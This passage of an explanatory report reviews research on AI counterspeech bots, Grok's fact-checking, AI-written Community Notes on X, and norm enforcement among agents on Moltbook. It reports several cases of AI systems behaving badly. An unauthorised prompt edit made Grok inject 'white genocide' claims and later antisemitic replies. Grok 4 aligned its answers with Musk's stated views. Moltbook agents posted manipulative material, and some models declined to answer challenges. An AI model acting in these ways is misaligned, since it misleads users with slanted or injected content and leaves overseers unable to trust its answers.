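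The researchers suggest letting persistent offenders reverse a ban by talking with a bot in good faith. This would give the angriest people a reason to take part and a way to contest their punishment, but also a reason to fake remorse. Even remorse that earned no reward did not predict better behaviour, so a moderator would have little basis for lifting a ban because of it.

### How bystanders rated Civilbot

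Unlike a private conversation, which bystanders never see, a public reply might encourage them to object to hateful posts themselves. In *Echoes of Norms*, Mengyao Wang and colleagues used a chatbot called Civilbot to study bystanders' reactions.

The researchers recruited 52 people aged 18 to 27 through the Chinese messaging app WeChat. All were active online and interested in sensitive issues, and said they opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. Each chose eight questions to read on a page modelled on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Under each question they saw some neutral answers, then a real hateful post about a group such as nurses or Koreans, and then a reply from Civilbot. A label showed that the bot belonged to the platform.

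GPT-5 had written the replies in advance, and the researchers checked them. The replies varied in three ways, making eight strategies, and every participant saw each strategy once:

- The reply was a question or a statement.
- Its tone was friendly or sharp.
- It appealed to reason, by giving facts or rebutting a claim, or to emotion, by denouncing the writer or supporting the people under attack.

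On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated Civilbot's replies 3.33 for credibility and 3.31 for how much they agreed with them, but only 2.84 for the strength of the bot's reasons. In interviews, many described the replies as formulaic or irrelevant. Some still found the bot reassuring because it showed that hateful comments had been opposed.

Appeals to reason scored clearly higher than appeals to emotion, both for argument quality and for how readily participants accepted the argument. The advantage in quality was large when the tone was friendly but not statistically significant when it was sharp. Emotional replies also raised a problem specific to bots. When Civilbot said it stood with a group, one participant objected, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words", but said they would believe a human who made the same statement.

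Participants expected Civilbot to be more civil than they were themselves. Their own replies to the hateful posts tended to be harsh, but several were uneasy about "a machine attacking a human", particularly when the original post was mild. They also noticed when the bot misread a post and argued against something its author had not meant. Although participants preferred the bot to be polite, some thought playful sarcasm could draw attention without starting a fight.

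### Letting the bot speak, or stepping in

Before and after each reply, participants rated their confidence in answering the hateful post and their wish to join the discussion. On average, both rose only slightly. The interviews suggest why, because Civilbot affected people in four different ways:

| | Bystander becomes more likely to speak | Bystander becomes less likely to speak |
|---|---|---|
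| Civilbot does well | Its reply supplies an argument or makes it easier to join in | Its reply makes another objection seem unnecessary |
| Civilbot does badly | Its reply leaves a mistake that the bystander wants to correct | Its failure makes the task look too difficult |

One participant thought that abuse of nurses had nothing to do with them until Civilbot's reply reminded them of nurses' work during the pandemic. Others were relieved to let the bot speak for them. One said, "I don't want to be the pioneer or opinion leader", and hoped to help by liking the replies instead.

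Civilbot's weaker replies also affected people in opposite ways. After it responded poorly to a post that called Asian Americans weak, one participant had no idea what to say, reasoning that the AI knew more about the subject than they did and had still failed. Another wanted to comment because Civilbot had "missed the point". The researchers suspect that confident people step in when the bot does badly and less confident people withdraw. Making the bot worse on purpose would be a mistake, because bad replies also discourage some people and may misrepresent the group the bot is defending.

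When members leave it to a bot to object to abuse, the forum may lose evidence of its norms, even if the bot's replies are excellent. If people stop objecting because Civilbot will, a newcomer trying to work out those norms sees objections only from the platform's software. Likes from members would partly solve this problem by showing that people agree with the bot.

The evidence is preliminary because the study measured intentions in a staged setting. Saying you want to join a discussion is much easier than arguing with a stranger who may insult you. A researcher was present, and one participant said they had kept quiet because they lacked privacy. The page showed no likes or comments from other users, although these strongly affect whether people join in on a real site. The interviews do not show how common each of the four reactions is.

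The researchers write that a friendly tone increased people's confidence and willingness to take part, but their test found no significant effect of tone on these ratings (p = 0.198). Whether a reply was a question or appealed to emotion also had no significant effect. The researchers did not compare these replies with a human's reply or with no reply, so people's confidence might have risen slightly anyway, from thinking about the post for longer.

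Software could also ask bystanders to reply to harmful comments instead of replying for them. A team led by Phoebe Yiqing Huang asked 15 content creators on Chinese platforms about this idea, as Williams (2025) reports in *Exploring AI Counterspeech Tools for Content Moderation*. When the software detected a harmful comment, it would invite some of the creator's followers to respond. The creators thought that replies from real people would be more credible than an AI's and could gradually change a community's culture. But they worried about bothering people who weren't interested, or inviting followers who would make the argument worse. They also feared that an AI replying on its own would make it unclear who was responsible for its words.

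### Departures from hate subreddits

Civilbot's audience disliked harshness from a machine, but harsh replies might still work on the people who receive them. The best evidence comes from hate subreddits, communities where it is normal to disparage people for their race, sex or another part of their identity. Outsiders sometimes go there to object, often rudely.

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2024) studied newcomers to 25 hate subreddits in *Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits*. They matched each newcomer whose first comment received a reply with a similar newcomer whose first comment did not, using the age of the account and the position, length and tone of the comment. They then checked who posted in other discussions. Newcomers who received polite counterspeech were about as likely to continue as those who received no reply, while those who received counterspeech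 that attacked them personally were 12 percent less likely to continue. If 50 in 100 would otherwise have posted again, about 44 would do so after a hostile reply.

A larger version of the study has since overturned this finding, which suggested that politeness was useless and hostility worked. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,513 newcomers to 104 hate subreddits. Those who had used hate speech were less likely to keep posting in these communities if they received counterspeech, and the toxicity of the counterspeech made no difference. However, newcomers who received toxic replies were more likely to stay hostile in the same discussion.

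The later result deserves more weight because the researchers covered four times as many communities and used a language model that was better at detecting counterspeech. In tests of the main detection program from 2024, only 31 percent of the comments it labelled as counterspeech were correctly labelled. Hickey and colleagues got similar results with a second program, but it was right only half the time. The 2024 version also defined hostility as an attack on the newcomer, while the 2026 version defined it as toxic language in general, so a personal attack might still have an effect of its own.

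Neither version was an experiment. The researchers tried to compare similar people but could not match them on intentions. Someone who drops in to post one outrageous comment may be especially likely to provoke a rebuke and may never have planned to come back.

### Whether departure is success

Wikipedia lost potential contributors when well-meaning newcomers left after a revert, but most outsiders would consider it a good thing for a hate subreddit to lose potential recruits. Hickey and colleagues argue that it can help when someone stops posting there, even if their beliefs stay the same, because their posts no longer spread hate and they get less approval from other members, which might have deepened their commitment. The researchers speculate that many newcomers are only toying with hateful ideas, often as jokes, and are therefore easy to put off.

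But a departure shows only that someone has stopped posting in a particular place. They may still read posts there, or move to a site where nobody will contradict them. In the 2024 study, people who had received counterspeech were as likely as others to be active somewhere on Reddit over the following year. This is mildly reassuring, because a mass move to other sites would probably have reduced their activity on Reddit. However, they may have used a more extreme forum as well as Reddit, or become more hateful there.

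After the first results came out, Keith Burghardt, one of the researchers, warned that an aggressive reply might push someone off Reddit while entrenching their views, according to Lee's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*. He did not recommend hostility even when it seemed to work, because it "drives negativity, and could create flame wars".

### Whether an agent should ever be hostile

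The 2026 results remove the main practical reason to build a hostile agent. If rude and polite counterspeech are equally likely to deter newcomers, and rudeness prolongs the dispute, an agent might as well be polite. This assumes people respond to a bot as they do to human critics, which nobody has tested in a hate subreddit. The reactions to Civilbot suggest people would tolerate less hostility from a bot than from a person.

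Another reason for politeness is that an agent will sometimes answer posts that are not hateful, as the Polish bot would have done without its reviewers. A polite reply to the wrong person is embarrassing, but a hostile one is abuse and could drive away people a forum wants to keep. Attacks made newcomers less likely to continue even in ordinary subreddits, and members of hate subreddits seem to put off their own recruits in the same way. *No Love Among Haters* (2023) simulated hate subreddits whose members stopped greeting newcomers with hostility, and found that these communities would become significantly more active.

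Some of Civilbot's audience thought that harsh replies from people were useful because they made hate unpleasant to post and expressed a sense of justice. But a person who answers a bigot sharply risks abuse in return, which shows other members how strongly that person feels. An agent's anger doesn't show anyone's commitment, because the agent risks nothing. An agent could also send the same insult to thousands of people in an hour.

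An agent can be firm without insulting the person it replies to. It can state that a claim is false, give the evidence and add that the forum does not accept such posts. Many of Civilbot's audience thought that any reply to slurs or mass harassment was pointless and might only draw attention to the abuse. They wanted someone to remove the post or suspend the account.

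## Grok and AI-written Community Notes on X

The counterspeaking bots on Twitter and Reddit answered people who had not asked for them. On X, a user who doubts a post can ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, by replying "@grok is this true?" Grok then posts an answer in the thread without anyone's approval, typically within seconds. X's other system, Community Notes, is slower. Volunteers propose short corrections with sources, and a correction appears beneath the post only if other volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Language models have been writing some of these notes since September 2025.

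### Grok's verdicts

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok or Perplexity, a rival bot on X, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

Many of the posts that people question are accurate. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 queries to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok clearly rated true or false, it rated 51.4 percent true. Community Notes cannot publicly confirm that a post is accurate, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors still wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in the sample.

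Renault and colleagues first compared Grok with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5 percent of the time, and they agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. In newer figures from the same team, which Wack and Warren cite, the two rates were 57.9 and 59.3 percent on 188 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with one another, but this is less reassuring because the professionals disagreed on about two in five posts. Some of these disagreements are probably mild. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same posts, they agreed on 52.6 percent, but one rated a post true and the other false in only 13.6 percent. The newer figures are for Grok-3, which xAI has since replaced.

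Grok does worse on some breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok still sometimes failed to identify manipulated material, but at other times was right and cited professional fact-checkers. Readers often can't easily tell whether an answer is accurate. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

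In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

### Fewer insults for people who invoke Grok

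Correcting a stranger in public risks abuse, and invoking Grok might reduce that risk. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 corrections of false claims about subjects such as vaccines, climate change and mass shootings. In 50 of them, users disputed the claim in their own words, and in the other 50 they cited Grok's assessment or asked it whether the claim was true. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 users who used their own words (72 percent) had received at least one personal attack, such as an insult to their intelligence, compared with none of the 50 who invoked Grok.

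Chance cannot explain a gap that large, but the users chose how to make the correction. People who call in Grok may already be politer or less inclined to argue. Asking "Is this true?" is also much milder than writing "this is a lie", and the person asking might believe the post. To isolate Grok's effect, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to make the same correction with or without it.

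The counting method may have widened the gap. The study included only corrections with at least one reply. Direct corrections needed a reply from another user to qualify, but Grok would normally answer anyone who asked it a question. If those answers counted as replies, some people who invoked Grok may have had no human response at all. The study also counted only attacks on the user. An angry poster may have insulted Grok instead, which spares the user but doesn't make the thread more civil. Caramancion acknowledges that the study cannot establish cause or show why people invoked Grok.

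### The instructions behind the answers

A user chooses which post Grok assesses, but xAI writes the system prompt, which takes priority over the user's request, just as a model maker's instructions take priority over a subreddit's rules. Three episodes in 2025 showed how much xAI's control of the system prompt matters.

In February, Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk or President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May, it began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in answers about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt each time, according to The Decoder (2025). In its statement on the May episode, reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 that morning.

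Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the May change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change.

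In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies. xAI blamed an instruction describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in xAI's published prompt history. Published prompts help outsiders only if Grok is actually using them. Willison urged xAI to publish each new prompt automatically, saying its manual process was clearly inadequate.

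Some of Grok's leanings may not come from a written instruction. Also in July, xAI reported that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a topic, it sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI attributed this to the model's own reasoning about who had made it. In response, the company added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis, which Willison found in the published changes. Reading the earlier prompt would probably not have revealed the problem.

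xAI therefore sets the norms for Grok's public answers, whether deliberately or by accident. One edit can change the answers in every thread at once, and readers find out from the answers themselves.

### How raters decide which notes appear

A Community Note has to pass a vote, though a simple majority is not enough. Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Software then fits a statistical model to the ratings. In simplified form, the model is:

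predicted rating = average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates each person's viewpoint from past ratings rather than from questions about politics, and places people who tend to agree close together on a scale. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that in practice this scale runs from left to right politically. The last term of the formula accounts for support that comes mainly from one side, so the helpfulness score measures support from both. X displays a note if that score is above a threshold.

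Suppose 20 equally lenient people rate two notes. Sixteen are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and four are on the right, with a viewpoint of +1.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | Halfway between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 of 16 (100 percent) | 0 of 4 (0 percent) | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| Note B | 12 of 16 (75 percent) | 3 of 4 (75 percent) | 75 percent | 75 percent |

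Note A would win a majority vote. The model fits its ratings with a shared level of 0.5 and a slant of −0.5, which gives a rating of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from people on the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from people on the right. Note B has a shared level of 0.75 and no slant. If the average rating across all notes is 0.3, subtracting it from each note's shared level gives helpfulness scores of 0.2 for note A and 0.45 for note B. With a threshold of 0.4, X would display only note B.

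The real calculation also pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system.

The rule measures agreement between people with different views, not accuracy. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours and runs her own AI note writer, describes a case from the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. A right-wing influencer presented screenshots of changing vote counts as evidence of fraud, and Musk amplified the claim. Law enforcement officials and the Associated Press, whose website the screenshots showed, disputed it. People and AI writers both proposed notes, but none passed. On a subject this partisan,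 a well-sourced note can end up like note A.

Besides disagreement among raters, a shortage of ratings keeps notes from appearing. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing*, an article for the news site Indicator, that about 88 percent of all notes are waiting for more ratings. Miller and colleagues found in June that 54 percent of the waiting notes had fewer than ten ratings, too few to appear even if every rater had approved.

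### Ratings for notes that models write

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and models write notes while only people rated them, and X adopted this approach. Outside developers can now run AI writers, which must first pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. A new writer may submit 10 notes a day, and the limit can rise to 500 if raters score its notes well. X labels the notes as AI-generated.

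Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. When the researchers instead sorted raters into three groups, the AI notes' advantage was almost as large among raters on the left but only about 0.01 among those on the right. Raters' comments suggest that they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

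However, X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. AI writers could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. To allow for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18) but were not significantly more likely to qualify for display.

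These raters preferred the AI text on average even though it was openly labelled. In the counterspeech experiment on X, prepared messages did better than Llama 3's replies, but those replies rebuked a person for a hateful post, while a note supplies facts about a claim. Note raters also volunteer to assess corrections and are usually not the people being corrected.

### X's own note writer

AI writers took over much of the note writing within a year. Their share of displayed notes was about 11 percent in December 2025, according to Indicator, and in the first three weeks of May 2026 eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent. It later emerged that X ran most of the leading accounts. DiResta reports that six accounts using X's program, the Community Writer, wrote 55 percent of displayed notes in September.

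The Community Writer uses an ordinary version of Grok and one that X trained on past notes and ratings. Other models predict which posts are likely to get a successful note, reject weak drafts and withdraw notes that start to get bad ratings. In June the program produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted roughly 40,000, of which raters approved about 3,600.

Miller and colleagues argue that this makes good use of volunteers' time. The Community Writer's notes received 22 percent of all ratings that month but made up 52 percent of the notes that X displayed. X cannot make raters approve its notes, but it influences which corrections they see. The same selection could also steer the program away from divisive claims, since notes that both sides already agree on are more likely to succeed.

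Community Notes was meant to move decisions about misinformation from the company to its users, but DiResta argues that X has taken back much of that power. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer works under the same quotas as any other AI writer and uses no private access to posts. But outside developers must pay to use Grok and search X, and few could afford to produce so many drafts. Notes are still harder for the company to control than Grok's replies because raters can reject them, including any that resulted from someone tampering with the Community Writer's prompt.

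The veto depends on people continuing to take part. In June, 42 percent of posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors were satisfied with the AI note and saw no need to write another. Some may instead have left the job to the bots, as some of Civilbot's audience did. Another working paper, which Indicator describes, found that people wrote, requested and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok arrived on X than earlier trends predicted.

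X has also been connecting the two systems. When people ask Grok about a post, their requests help put it in the AI note writers' queue. The Engadget article *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that since February 2026, when a contributor requests a note, an AI also drafts one, which contributors then rate and suggest changes to.

AI writers have helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86 percent since September 2025, but most doubtful posts still have none. Wack and Warren's main sample contained 29,294 posts that someone had asked Grok about, and 3.3 percent of them carried a displayed note. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 percent of false claims about the US midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election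 falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Notes can also arrive after most readers have seen the post. In July Musk said that X would message people when a post they had seen later received a note (Campbell, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, 2026).

Grok still answers far more questions than Community Notes does, but at busy times it now replies only to paying subscribers.

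## Moltbook and the reproducibility of agents' interventions

Moltbook is a forum that imitates Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post there. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and its agents write posts, comment, vote and form topic communities called submolts. People are "welcome to observe", according to the homepage tagline quoted in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). By June the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, though only about 207,000 of them had a verified human owner. Researchers can use Moltbook to study whether agents hold one another to norms when hardly any people are there to do it.

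People still shape what happens on Moltbook. Most agents run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the owner writes files that set out the agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, which make it more of a "programmable persona" than an independent actor. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that every 30 minutes, an agent also downloads a checklist of instructions from Moltbook's server and works through it. An agent's posts therefore depend on its model, its owner's instructions and the platform's, as *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) also notes.

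Some of the "agents" on Moltbook are people. A Wired journalist posted on the site by copying the commands that agents use. Moltbook has since required agents to solve a puzzle when they post, but a person can get an AI to solve it.

Each submolt has an owner and moderators, who can pin posts and enforce local norms, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). Other members seem to have done little to help them. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first six weeks and found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Agents cast only 1,084 downvotes on those comments. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

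Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). The studies of Moltbook's members described here use data from before the sale, so the forum may work differently now.

### Complaints about a flood of token posts

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,335 agents over roughly the same period and reached a very different conclusion, that agents settle on community norms and "actively enforce them". They used software to group posts with similar meanings in each of the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts. A language model then read ten typical posts from each group and judged whether they followed a clear norm. It found at least one group that did in 130 of the submolts (69 percent).

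At best, this method finds descriptive norms, because similar posts show only what members commonly do. That may be a pattern that agents copy even though it is useless. Feng and colleagues checked the language model's judgement on posts made under mbc-20, a system for trading crypto tokens on Moltbook. The model recognised these posts almost perfectly, but they all contain the same kind of computer code and are about the easiest pattern to spot. The check is therefore weak evidence that the model can identify subtler norms.

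The evidence of enforcement came from the same system, mbc-20, which agents used to create tokens by posting lines of code. On 9 February, 96 percent of the day's posts were mbc-20 posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing this activity in ordinary language in submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent objected that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints also came from 30 submolts that the token-creating posts had not reached, which the researchers take as a sign that agents enforce norms across community boundaries.

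Agents can clearly write objections to spam, but all 305 complaints concern one unusually blatant flood, and they were posts about the problem, not replies to the accounts causing it. The researchers also did not test whether the complaints made anyone stop. Complaints that do not stop offenders could still inform newcomers of a norm, but almost two-thirds of posts on the forum get no comments, so few newcomers may read them.

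Instructions from the platform may have done more. On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotions in its main submolt. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that such posts fell by 83 percent between the weeks before and the weeks after, from about 24,000 to 4,000 a day. Some of this drop would probably have happened anyway, since the number of posts had already peaked. The drop also didn't last, and cryptocurrency posts rose to more than half of the submolt's total after Moltbook changed several other instructions on 25 February.

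Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents follow strict limits and numbered steps but ignore general advice. For example, Moltbook had long encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, but they rarely did. Around March, Moltbook made upvoting an explicit part of the checklist, and the share of comments with an upvote then rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

### Criticism that went unanswered

Members can also maintain a norm by challenging someone who breaks it, if that person takes notice. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this happens on Moltbook. It pairs five submolts with subreddits on similar subjects, such as m/philosophy with r/philosophy, and uses Reddit comments written before language models became common.

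Their software looked for challenges by searching for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong". A challenge is a reply that disputes an earlier comment or asks for evidence, and a repair is an attempt to resolve the problem, for example by clarifying the comment, correcting it or supplying the evidence. The last row of the table comes from a separate analysis in which GPT-5.4 judged whether a reply was a real repair.

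| What followed a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone replied to it | 58.8 percent | 1.8 percent |
| The challenged author came back | 40.9 percent | 1.2 percent |
| The author came back and made a repair in a continuing exchange | 34.4 percent | 0.4 percent |

The phrase search was much less accurate on Moltbook. GPT-5.4 judged that 66 percent of the "challenges" found on Reddit were real, compared with 22 percent on Moltbook, where many of the comments presumably needed no answer. Dividing each platform's reply rate by its share of real challenges gives about 89 percent for Reddit and 8 percent for Moltbook. This correction is rough because it assumes nobody replied to the false challenges. It reduces the ratio of Reddit's rate to Moltbook's from about 33 to about 11, which is still a large difference.

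Little of the gap comes from how people react to criticism in particular. Reddit users often return to their conversations anyway, and a challenge made them only 6.1 percentage points more likely to return than another reply at a similar point in the same thread did. Moltbook has few conversations to return to, since only 6.4 percent of comments in the five submolts answered another comment, compared with 66.3 percent in the subreddits.

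The models themselves can respond to criticism. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated 48,000 replies with four models, varying whether the model could read the challenge, whether it received a notification and whether it could take more than one turn. GPT-5.4 used the language of repair 40.9 percent of the time when it could read the challenge and 7.8 percent of the time when it could not. Many agents on Moltbook probably never saw the criticism they received. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the site's checklist didn't include checking for replies to their own posts until about 1 March, two weeks after the data for the Reddit comparison ended. Adding that step made no visible difference in the next four days, though that may have been too short a time to see one.

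Other agents had stopped running, and some had instructions to keep quiet. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the rules for one cautious agent, which had to "disengage" if another agent challenged it. An observer who saw only its silence could not tell whether the cause was the model, the owner or the platform.

### One criticism put to many models

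Three of the same researchers, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, measured how much an agent's response to a challenge depends on the way someone has set it up. They drew on about 71,000 pairs from nine communities on Reddit and Moltbook. Each pair consists of a post and a comment that challenges it. A model had to take the part of the original poster, and the researchers sorted its responses into three classes:

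- Repair is a reply that deals with the substance of the challenge.
- Minimal acknowledgement is a brief reply such as "thanks" or "noted".
- No action means that the model declines to reply.

The researchers originally had a fourth class for replies that escalate the dispute, but they merged it with repair because its labels proved unreliable. An angry retort can therefore count as a repair. The main results use the share of challenges that a model declined to answer, which is easier to interpret.

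That share varied with four choices that someone makes when deploying an agent:

1. The version of the model. A company can change this without notice. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, the name "opus" refers to whichever version of Claude Opus is current, so two people who use the name on different days may get different models.
2. Whether the model is open-weight or closed-weight. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps it on its own computers.
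3. The company that provides the model.
4. The policy in the system prompt.

Even without a policy, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 51.5 percent of challenges, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B declined almost none.

### How much a new version changes

The best evidence on model versions comes from two OpenAI models. On the same challenges, pooled across the nine communities, GPT-5.4 declined 12.6 percent and its successor GPT-5.5 declined 40.5 percent. The decision to answer or decline therefore changed for at least about 28 of every 100 challenges, and the number could be as high as 53 if GPT-5.5 answered every challenge that GPT-5.4 declined.

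The difference was 50.3 points for r/Showerthoughts, where people post passing thoughts, but only 3.3 points for r/buildapc, where they discuss building computers. A company that tested the new version only on r/buildapc would have missed almost all of the change.

The size of the difference also depends on the prompt. This comparison appears to have used a prompt that asked what the original poster would "likely write back" and told the model to give no response if a typical user would not reply. In another test, the prompt addressed the model as the poster and asked how it would respond. GPT-5.4 then declined 3.9 percent of challenges and GPT-5.5 6.8 percent, a difference of only 2.9 points. The upgrade may have changed the model's predictions about typical users more than its own readiness to reply. The 27.9-point difference is the effect of this upgrade under one prompt, and the same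 effect should not be expected elsewhere.

The evidence on Claude is much weaker. In r/buildapc, Claude Opus 4.6 declined 32 percent of challenges and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 7 percent. The paper's introduction attributes this 25-point difference to a silent change of version. But the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from only 40 responses and has a margin of error of 15 points. The two versions barely differed in the Moltbook communities that the researchers checked.

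An appendix to the paper also contradicts the introduction. It attributes only about 2.5 of the 25 points to the model version, 12.5 to the software that Claude Code wraps around the model, and about 10 to Claude Code's standard system prompt. These estimates are also rough, since they rest on 40 responses per condition. They are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that both versions ran in the same software with the same system prompt, because then neither the software nor the prompt could explain a difference between the versions. Zhang and colleagues had decided to emphasise only differences of at least 10 points that were two to three times the margin of error. The 25-point difference does not meet this standard, because it is less than twice its 15-point margin of error.

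### What "visible" and "hidden" meant

Zhang and colleagues also compared "visible" challenges, which other commenters can see, with "hidden" ones, which they can't. An earlier finding was that agents decline more often when a challenge is public, and the researchers wanted to know whether that depends on the model or on how people access it. The table gives the share of challenges that each model declined. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

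| Model | Weights | Visible | Hidden | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | Closed | 51.3 percent | 20.0 percent | +31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 accessed directly | Closed | 40.5 percent | 35.4 percent | +5.1 |
| Codex | Closed | 17.2 percent | 6.8 percent | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 6.8 percent | 2.0 percent | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 3.9 percent | 0.0 percent | +3.9 |
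| gpt-oss-20B | Open | 23.6 percent | 65.9 percent | −42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open | 23.7 percent | 32.4 percent | −8.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Open | 6.2 percent | 7.1 percent | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 0.0 percent | 0.0 percent | 0 |

All the closed-weight models declined more of the visible challenges, and none of the open-weight models did. OpenAI's own closed-weight and open-weight models differed in this way, so the company alone cannot explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training teaches closed-weight models to back off when a user objects.

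The prompts, however, vary whether the model is shown the challenge, not who else can see it. In the visible condition, the prompt includes the challenge. In the hidden condition, it omits the text, states that someone has replied and instructs the model to respond to "whatever reply they might have made". The experiment therefore compares responses to a known criticism with responses to an unknown one. It provides no evidence about whether an agent behaves differently in front of an audience, which is what a forum's moderators would want to know.

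Size may also explain the contrast between open and closed models. The four open-weight models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Companies don't disclose the sizes of the closed models, but the researchers estimate that Claude has far more than 200 billion parameters. A small model may be worse at understanding an odd request to answer a comment it cannot read. Testing large open-weight models would help separate the two explanations. Three of the five closed-weight differences are also smaller than the 10 points the researchers required for a main result.

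The two rows for Claude are more informative, because both involve the same version of the model. The gap between visible and hidden challenges was about six times as large inside Claude Code as with direct access. Someone who learned only that an agent "uses Claude Opus 4.7" would not know which gap to expect.

### Clear orders and rules that need judgement

Instructions had the largest and most predictable effect. Zhang and colleagues tried several policies in the prompt, including one that told the model to decline every challenge and one that told it to answer every challenge in substance. A third asked for judgement. The model was to respond if the challenge raised "a substantive point worth engaging", and could decline if it was off-topic or in bad faith. These are the shares that each model declined:

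| Model | No policy | Policy that needs judgement | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 percent | 66.5 percent | 93.5 percent |
| Codex | 12.3 percent | 40.6 percent | 100 percent |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.2 percent | 40.9 percent | 100 percent |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 percent | 31.7 percent | 100 percent |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0 percent | 33.4 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 percent | 0.0 percent | 94.2 percent |

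No model declined when the policy was to answer everything. Some of the exceptions to the "decline everything" policy were measurement errors. The researchers checked ten replies that Llama seemed to have written in violation of the policy and found that five were refusals with an explanation.

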